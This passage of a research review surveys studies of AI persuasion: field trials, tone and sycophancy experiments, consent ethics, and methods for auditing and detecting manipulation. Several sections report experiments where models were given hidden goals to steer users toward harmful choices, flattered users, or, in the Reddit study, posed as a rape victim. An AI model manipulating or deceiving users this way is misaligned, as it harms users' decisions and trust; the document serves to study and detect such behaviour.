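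Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterm elections and finds none. When one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations gained traction with real audiences. The response rate is good evidence that strangers ignore chatbots, but the election result is much weaker evidence that AI advertising failed to persuade, because many other things affect how people vote. None of these examples involves an assistant that people had chosen to consult.

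The strongest evidence on the other side comes from people's behavior. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with championship debaters, also reports a fundraising experiment. The AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the donations were fractions of a pound, so people may respond differently when more money is at stake.

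In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Those who did mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how their expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economics stayed much the same.

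*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found no such effect on behaviour. Participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They judged the AI more convincing and trustworthy than the human, but donations were about the same in all three groups. This doesn't necessarily contradict the fundraising result. Unlike a fundraiser, an adviser might encourage some people to give and others to keep their money, and the two effects would cancel out in the average.

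Most of these findings are compatible, because influence on a population depends on both how many people a message reaches and how much it moves each of them. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes this point about digital messages in general. Laboratory experiments measure a message's effect on people who hear it, and the sceptics are right that few people hear it when a campaign has to seek them out. But in the field experiment, brief arguments had little effect even on the people who heard them, so reach isn't the only problem.

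### Cues that need no opening

The argument about attention applies much less to tone, fluency or warmth. The stealth assistant found an opportunity to bring up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, but an assistant with a confident tone can use that tone in every answer. Its users are also paying some attention, since they asked the question. Velez and colleagues didn't vary any of these cues, so the small effect they found can't show that the cues have little effect in ordinary use.

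A trial of tone would also need to measure a different outcome. The stealth assistant always pushed people towards one side of one issue, whereas a confident tone could make them slightly more likely to believe whatever the assistant says. Someone might become surer about a tax rule, a plumbing repair and a medicine's side effect without changing their view of basic income, so a trial that measured opinion on a single issue would miss the effect.

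Users' reactions might not limit such influence either. People in the stealth group liked the assistant a little less, but pleasant cues can make users like an assistant more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

#### What happens over days and weeks

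The effect of a cue might shrink as users learn that it means little, or grow as they come to trust the assistant. Longer studies give some reason to expect it to grow. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an assistant about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the assistant remembered earlier conversations, another had survey answers about the participant, and a third had no personal information. In all three groups, people felt closer to the assistant over time, rated it as more competent and reported following more of its advice.

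Personalisation added little to this. In the first session it seemed to reduce advice uptake, which was about 0.4 SD lower than with the ordinary assistant. The version with a memory had nothing stored yet, so its instructions on how to personalise answers may have caused the difference. Because every group used an assistant, the study can't separate the effect of repeated use from other changes over the week, such as the daily change of topic.

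The longest experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* assigned 1,364 people either to talk to one of the three assistants every other day for three weeks or to use no assistant. The assistants had the same instructions on tone and formatting and differed only in how they responded to users' views. People who had the sycophantic assistant felt more understood than those who had the neutral one and intended more strongly to act on its advice, but they were no more certain of their own views. Their feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the assistant kept no record of earlier conversations.

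Researchers can vary an assistant's manner for weeks while holding its other instructions constant. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that compared text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice, and found that the mode affected users' emotional dependence. These studies do not measure whether an assistant's manner makes people believe more of what it tells them, including things that are wrong.

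### A trial of tone in ordinary use

A team could answer that question with a platform like the one Velez and colleagues built. Confident wording is a good first cue to test, because software can edit it while leaving most claims unchanged. One model would write each answer, and another would rewrite it in a plain or an assertive tone, depending on the user's group. Blind raters would check a sample, as with any matched responses.

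The team should assign the tone when people enrol, not after they have got used to the assistant. In the basic income trial, the assistant seemed the same until basic income came up. But a switch from plain to assertive wording after four weeks would affect every answer at once, and users might notice the change even if they would never have noticed the tone itself.

Choosing which beliefs to measure is harder. If the team asks people about claims from their own conversations, the two groups may rate different claims, because the tone may affect what people ask. The team can partly solve this by paying everyone to ask the same few questions each week, on subjects such as food labels or household repairs, among their ordinary conversations. It can record beliefs about these subjects at enrolment and compare the groups on identical claims. It can then use claims from people's own conversations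 to check whether the result also holds for questions they chose themselves.

| Outcome | How the team could measure it |
|---|---|
| Belief | Ratings of claims from the shared questions, at enrolment and several days after the answer |
| Misplaced belief | The same ratings for answers that fact-checkers find to be wrong |
| Checking | How often users open sources or ask a follow-up question |
| Action | Whether users followed the advice, and a small choice with real money |
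| Memory | What users think they believed at enrolment |
| Awareness | A choice between plain and assertive versions of an answer, at the end of the trial |

Wrong answers matter most here because they show whether the tone misleads people. The team shouldn't plant errors, since an assistant in daily use will make some anyway. But the team will need enough shared questions to collect a useful number of errors.

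Eight weeks of use would give people time to learn whether the tone is informative. But whether the effect grows or shrinks over that time should be a secondary question. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that one short article or video clip can affect opinions for up to a week, but concluded that detecting effects that build up over several exposures would take an unrealistic number of people. The team should also commit in advance to a survey a month after the trial, whatever the first results show. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to use the chatbot Replika or play word games for three weeks, then checked four weeks later how much they were still doing so. The same check would show whether a tone keeps people using an assistant after they are no longer paid to.

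The basic income trial, with about 2,600 people answering the final survey, had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.05 SD in either direction. A tone trial of that size could therefore miss an effect as small as the one Velez and colleagues found, though averaging each person's ratings over many claims would help.

### Consent and debriefing

Researchers can't tell participants everything before a trial of covert influence, because a warning can weaken the persuasion they are trying to measure. They can still obtain meaningful consent. Velez and colleagues told people how long the study would take, what it paid and that they might see persuasive information. Two university ethics offices judged the study exempt, and the platform alerted the researchers when a conversation looked sensitive or unsafe. For a trial of tone, researchers could explain in the consent form that the study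 compares styles of answer, that some may affect what people believe, and that participants will learn the details at the end.

The usual example of what to avoid is a covert experiment by researchers from Zurich on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The researchers posted AI-written arguments from anonymous accounts without telling users they were in a study. The AI posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among other things. Linch reports that it changed minds at a rate in the 98th percentile of the forum's users, and argues that the deception makes the result more realistic because people who use AI to manipulate others won't follow research ethics. Researchers can test a confident or friendly manner without a false identity, so this argument doesn't justify similar deception in a trial of tone, even if it is true of fraudsters.

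Even when users have consented to a test, the assistant should use its ordinary wording if they are in distress or ask about medical, legal or large financial decisions, where the harm could be greater. A small pilot can reveal problems that nobody predicted. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that their assistant sometimes intensified the emotional content of a conversation, and they changed its instructions before the main study.

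Afterwards, Akbulut and colleagues debriefed everyone, including people who had dropped out. They explained the study's purpose and which version each person had used, and offered to delete their data permanently. A trial of tone should also give each participant a list of the wrong answers they received, with corrections, because participants who learn only that the assistant sounded too sure won't know which of their beliefs to revise.

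The follow-up survey makes it hard to decide when to correct participants' errors. If the researchers correct them at eight weeks, they can't measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted, but if they wait another month, they leave people misinformed for longer. They could correct the wrong answers at eight weeks and use only the right ones to measure how long the effect of tone lasts.

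## Auditing what the assistant says

An audit of an assistant's answers needs no participants, so a tester can repeat it for every new version. A trial with real users takes months, and a developer can release several versions in that time. An audit can show that the assistant sounds surer about one side of a question than the other, but not whether this changes anyone's mind.

### Mirrored prompts

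The basic method is to compare answers to *mirrored prompts*, which are pairs of requests that differ only in the side they take.

1. Write the pairs. "Make the case for congestion charges" and "Make the case against congestion charges" form one pair. In other pairs, the user should lean one way ("I'd rather rent than buy. Is that sensible?") and then the other, because an assistant is more likely to praise someone who has made a choice.
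2. Sample many answers to each prompt. An assistant's wording varies from one answer to the next, so each answer should come from a new conversation with the settings that ordinary users get.
3. Count the cues. These include hedges ("might"), boosters ("clearly"), praise ("great question") and loaded terms ("scheme" for "programme"). Dividing by the number of sentences stops long answers from scoring higher just because they are long. The tester should also count plain statements, since people seem to trust those most.
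4. Check the counts by having people label a sample of the sentences without knowing what the software found.
5. Compare the two sides topic by topic, then repeat the audit on an earlier version of the assistant or on another model.

Such audits can be large. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes 3,240 new prompt pairs, across 60 broad categories and nine task types, for a method Anthropic calls "Paired Prompts".

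*Clash of Languages* (2026) applied the idea to hedging across 11 models, 14 topics and 16 languages. Every model hedged more on average when arguing against a proposal than when arguing for one, with an average gap of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap appeared in all 16 languages, ranging from 0.18 to 0.71. It was well above average in English and German and small in Swahili and Japanese, so an audit in one language may not give the right figure for another.

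The models may have favoured the positions on the "for" side, or they may hedge more whenever a prompt asks for a case against something. A tester can distinguish these explanations by wording each topic both ways. If a model hedges when arguing against legalising a drug and also when arguing against banning it, it is responding to the word "against" rather than to a position on drugs.

Comparing an assistant's answers to mirrored prompts can't reveal a cue that it uses equally on both sides, such as flattery or an overconfident tone.

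### Choosing a baseline

No wording is neutral, so a count of hedges means little without a baseline. Each possible baseline leaves some persuasion undetected.

| Compare the answers with | A difference suggests that | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for the opposite side | The assistant favours one side | One side may have better evidence |
| An earlier version of the assistant | An update changed its wording | Both versions may share a slant |
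| Another company's model | This assistant is unusual | All models may share a slant |
| Text written by people | The assistant writes differently from people | The texts may differ in length and purpose |
| The accuracy of the claims | The assistant sounds surer than it should | Some questions have no right answer |

On factual questions, an assistant's confidence should match its accuracy, even if that means treating the two sides unequally. An assistant that hedges equally when it argues that vaccines cause autism and when it argues that they don't is misleading its users. Equal treatment is a more reasonable default on questions about values, but people disagree about which questions those are.

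The tester also has to decide how to score refusals. The grading instructions in *Clash of Languages* accept a refusal as long as the model refuses both sides.

### Whether a difference could be due to chance

Suppose hedges appear in 12% of 1,000 sentences that the assistant wrote for one side of a set of questions, and in 20% of 1,000 sentences for the other. If the sentences are independent, the standard error of the difference is

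√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. The 8-point gap is then almost five standard errors, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

But sentences from the same answer aren't independent. An answer that begins cautiously will usually stay cautious, so 20 sentences from one answer provide less information than 20 sentences from different answers. To correct for this, the tester multiplies the standard error by

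√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of sentences per answer and ρ is the correlation between sentences in the same answer. If each side's 1,000 sentences come from 50 answers of 20 sentences, and ρ is 0.2, the multiplier is √4.8, or about 2.2. The standard error rises to about 3.6 points, and the gap shrinks to 2.2 standard errors. That is still some evidence of a difference, but far less than the first calculation suggested.

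Answers on the same topic also resemble one another, so it is safer to calculate the gap for each topic and treat the topics as the sample. If the gap averages 8 points across 30 topics, with a standard deviation of 15 points between topics, its standard error is 15/√30, or about 2.7 points. The average gap is then about 2.9 standard errors from zero.

A tester who counts many cues will also find some differences by chance. With 55 cues and the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant even if the assistant treated both sides alike. The tester should choose the main cues before looking at the answers, or use a stricter threshold.

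### An audit that flagged almost everything

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques instead of single words. They turned 40 Reddit posts about mental health, marketing, politics and general knowledge into questions, then simulated 6,000 conversations. A language model played users with 15 styles of reply, such as venting or arguing. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, played the assistant. The researchers told the assistant to be persuasive in half of the conversations and only to continue the conversation in the other half.

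Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each of the assistant's turns with up to three techniques from a list of 40. Although the assistant had no instructions to persuade, 7,654 of its 7,657 turns contained at least one technique. The most common were logical appeal, in 68.9% of turns, and framing, in 34.3%.

A measure that flags 99.96% of turns can't distinguish a manipulative assistant from an ordinary one, because no assistant could score noticeably higher. The list of techniques includes much of what makes an answer useful. For example, the labelling instructions use an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings as an example of a logical appeal. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that a message can contain a technique without being persuasive.

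The rates for individual techniques show a change in behaviour that the total count of flagged turns was already too high to reveal. When the models were instructed to persuade, logical appeals rose to 77.4% and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, while encouragement to reflect fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%. GPT-5 used framing 8.3 points more often than average, and Qwen3 offered more affirmation and encouragement. But each turn could receive at most three labels, so encouragement to reflect may have fallen partly because framing took its place.

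#### The comparison with people

The researchers also labelled 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts. Only 63.4% contained a technique and only 22.6% contained a logical appeal, but appeals to negative emotion and personal experience were more common than in the models' answers. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that people tend to use the peripheral route, while models tend to use the central one. However, the labels don't show how people read the text, and a list of reasons can itself act as a peripheral cue.

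Length may explain part of the difference, since a longer answer has room for more techniques. The labelling model also ran with different settings on the comments, and its labels for them agreed less with the experts' labels.

#### How reliable the labels were

Two experts labelled 53 of the AI responses. Their agreement is given as *kappa*, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. After discussion, their kappa was 0.847 across all decisions but only 0.597 when each technique counted equally, so they probably agreed less about the rarer techniques.

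The labelling model's precision was 58.3%, so about four in ten of its labels matched neither expert's. Errors this common could produce a difference of a few points between two models. The 18-point rise in framing is harder to explain this way.

### Word lists and judge models

An auditor can count cues with word lists or use a *judge model*, a language model that labels or scores text. Word lists cost little to run and give the same result every time, but they ignore context, so a list of boosters that includes "certain" will count "nobody can be certain" as confident. A judge model can label that sentence correctly, but its labels depend on its instructions and can change when the developer updates it.

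Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, provide one of the more elaborate sets of word lists and rules. It measures 55 features of English text and groups them into 15 dimensions, such as evidence, politeness, urgency and style. Hedges lower the score for authority. Most features get a score of

1 − e^(−0.5r)

where r is the number of matches per 100 words. Two matches give a score of 0.63 and eight give 0.98, so the score barely separates heavy use from very heavy use. An auditor who cares about that difference should keep the raw counts.

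The index measures roughly what it is meant to. Gong and colleagues showed people pairs of texts, one scoring high and the other low on one dimension, without revealing the scores. People agreed with the index about which text was higher on that dimension in 86.2% of 289 comparisons. The index could therefore help a tester check that matched responses differ only in the intended cue, but it tends to miss irony, implicit framing and arguments that run across several sentences.

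#### Whether detectors predict belief change

Detecting a persuasive technique is easier than predicting whether it will persuade anyone. Gong and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a simple statistical model on Anthropic data that records people's attitudes before and after they read an argument. GPT-4o found 98.4% of the cases in which the reader moved by more than one point towards the argument, but only 32.6% of the cases it picked were correct. Together with its overall accuracy, these figures imply that it picked about 99% of all cases, so its answers gave almost no information about which arguments were persuasive. The statistical model, which used the index's features, was right in 35.9% of the cases it picked, slightly above the roughly 33% of all cases that were persuasive. GPT-4o had only a minimal prompt, and newer judge models may do better.

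*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation detectors on conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers recorded the beliefs of 1,035 people before and after they chatted with the model about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. For some participants, the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or beneficial. The researchers then scored every transcript with prompts from four existing methods of detecting manipulation or rating persuasion.

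Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for under 2% of the variation. This was a hard test because people who moved away from the model's position counted as much as people who moved towards it. Even so, the number of manipulative tactics in a transcript is not a reliable estimate of how much the model influenced the user.

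Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's final rating, with correlations between predicted and actual change of 0.38 to 0.46. But the models could also see the first rating, which helps because of regression to the mean, and the user's own replies, which can show that the user was persuaded (for example, "good point"). The assistant's wording may therefore explain only some of this success. The best model's typical error was about 20 points, compared with about 22 for guessing that everyone changed by the average amount.

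### When slanted conversations are rare

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if it is looking for something rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations is slanted. A detector flags 90% of the slanted ones (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the others (its specificity). Out of 100,000 conversations, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 slanted conversations | 90 | 10 |
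| 99,900 other conversations | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are correct, which is under 2%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, because there would still be 4,995 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99.91%. A second detector with the same accuracy could recheck the flagged conversations. If its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 24% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but two judge models would probably make many of the same mistakes.

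The same detector can still help compare versions of an assistant. If an update raised the share of slanted conversations from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the share of flagged conversations would rise from 5.1% to 5.9%. With 20,000 conversations from each version, that difference is about 3.4 standard errors. The comparison works only if the false alarm rate stays the same. An update that made harmless answers more emphatic could raise that rate from 5% to 6% and look like an increase in slant, so people should check a sample of alarms from both versions.

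### How often a model manipulates and whether it works

Google DeepMind (2026) distinguishes a model's *propensity* to manipulate (how often it tries) from its *efficacy* (whether it changes minds). An audit of answers can measure only propensity. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers measured both for Gemini 3 Pro.

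The study's 10,101 participants in Britain, the US and India each considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. For one group, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. For a second group, it had the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards with one-sided information instead of talking to a model.

A judge model searched the conversations about policy for eight tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. It found them in 30.3% of responses from the model with instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% of responses from the model with only a hidden goal. Yet the two models did not reliably differ in their effect on people's views of the policies. In the investment task, the instructions led more people to hold their existing beliefs more strongly, but didn't lead more people to change sides.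 In the supplement task, the instructions did lead more people to change sides.

Contrary to what an auditor might expect, people changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it disparaged other groups. This doesn't prove that appeals to fear backfire, because the model may have turned to them when people resisted.

The eight tactics also don't include confident wording, fluency or selective emphasis, so the 8.8% figure doesn't measure how often the model used peripheral cues.

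Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, describes five ways of evaluating influence. In rough order of cost, they are:

- tests of whether a model refuses to influence people
- automated conversations with simulated users
- attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour
- monitoring of real chat logs
- randomised trials with people.

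Gausen argues that automated tests are good at showing when a model starts to behave persuasively, but that measuring the effect on people requires trials, because that effect depends on the user and the context.

Refusal tests cover even less than an audit of ordinary answers. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation when asked. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never tried to on extreme topics, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A model could pass this test and still slant its everyday answers when nobody has asked it to persuade.

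### Hidden goals without a list of tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) provides more evidence that looking for known tactics isn't enough. Its 233 participants considered imaginary situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or facing criticism at work, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options before and after talking to one of three versions of GPT-4o. One tried to help, one had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and one had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

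| Type of decision | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal, but the pattern is the same.

The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these rates. Each manipulative group made only about 115 financial decisions, so the study could have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The assistant without the list also had more than a goal to work from, since its instructions awarded it points for success and told it to consider the user's personality and emotions before choosing a strategy.

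Most people rated the manipulative assistants as helpful. In the financial tasks, 13.2% of people whose assistant had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics. Nobody had asked them about motives, so others may have been suspicious without saying so. Still, the tactics may have made the manipulation easier to spot without making it more effective.

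Even the neutral assistant left people worse off in more than a quarter of financial decisions. Sabour and colleagues acknowledge that the model's own biases may have affected these results, so an auditor who used the neutral assistant as a baseline could be comparing one biased assistant with another.

Uneven treatment of the options might reveal a hidden goal even when the tactics don't. In the experiment with sponsored books, the persuasive chatbots wrote longer and more confident descriptions of the books they were promoting. An auditor can look for this without knowing the assistant's goal. For example, the auditor can describe two invented fitness trackers with different features, ask the assistant which to buy, then swap the brand names and ask again. The assistant favours a brand if its praise and caveats move with the names, but it may have a good reason for its preference if they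 stay with the features.
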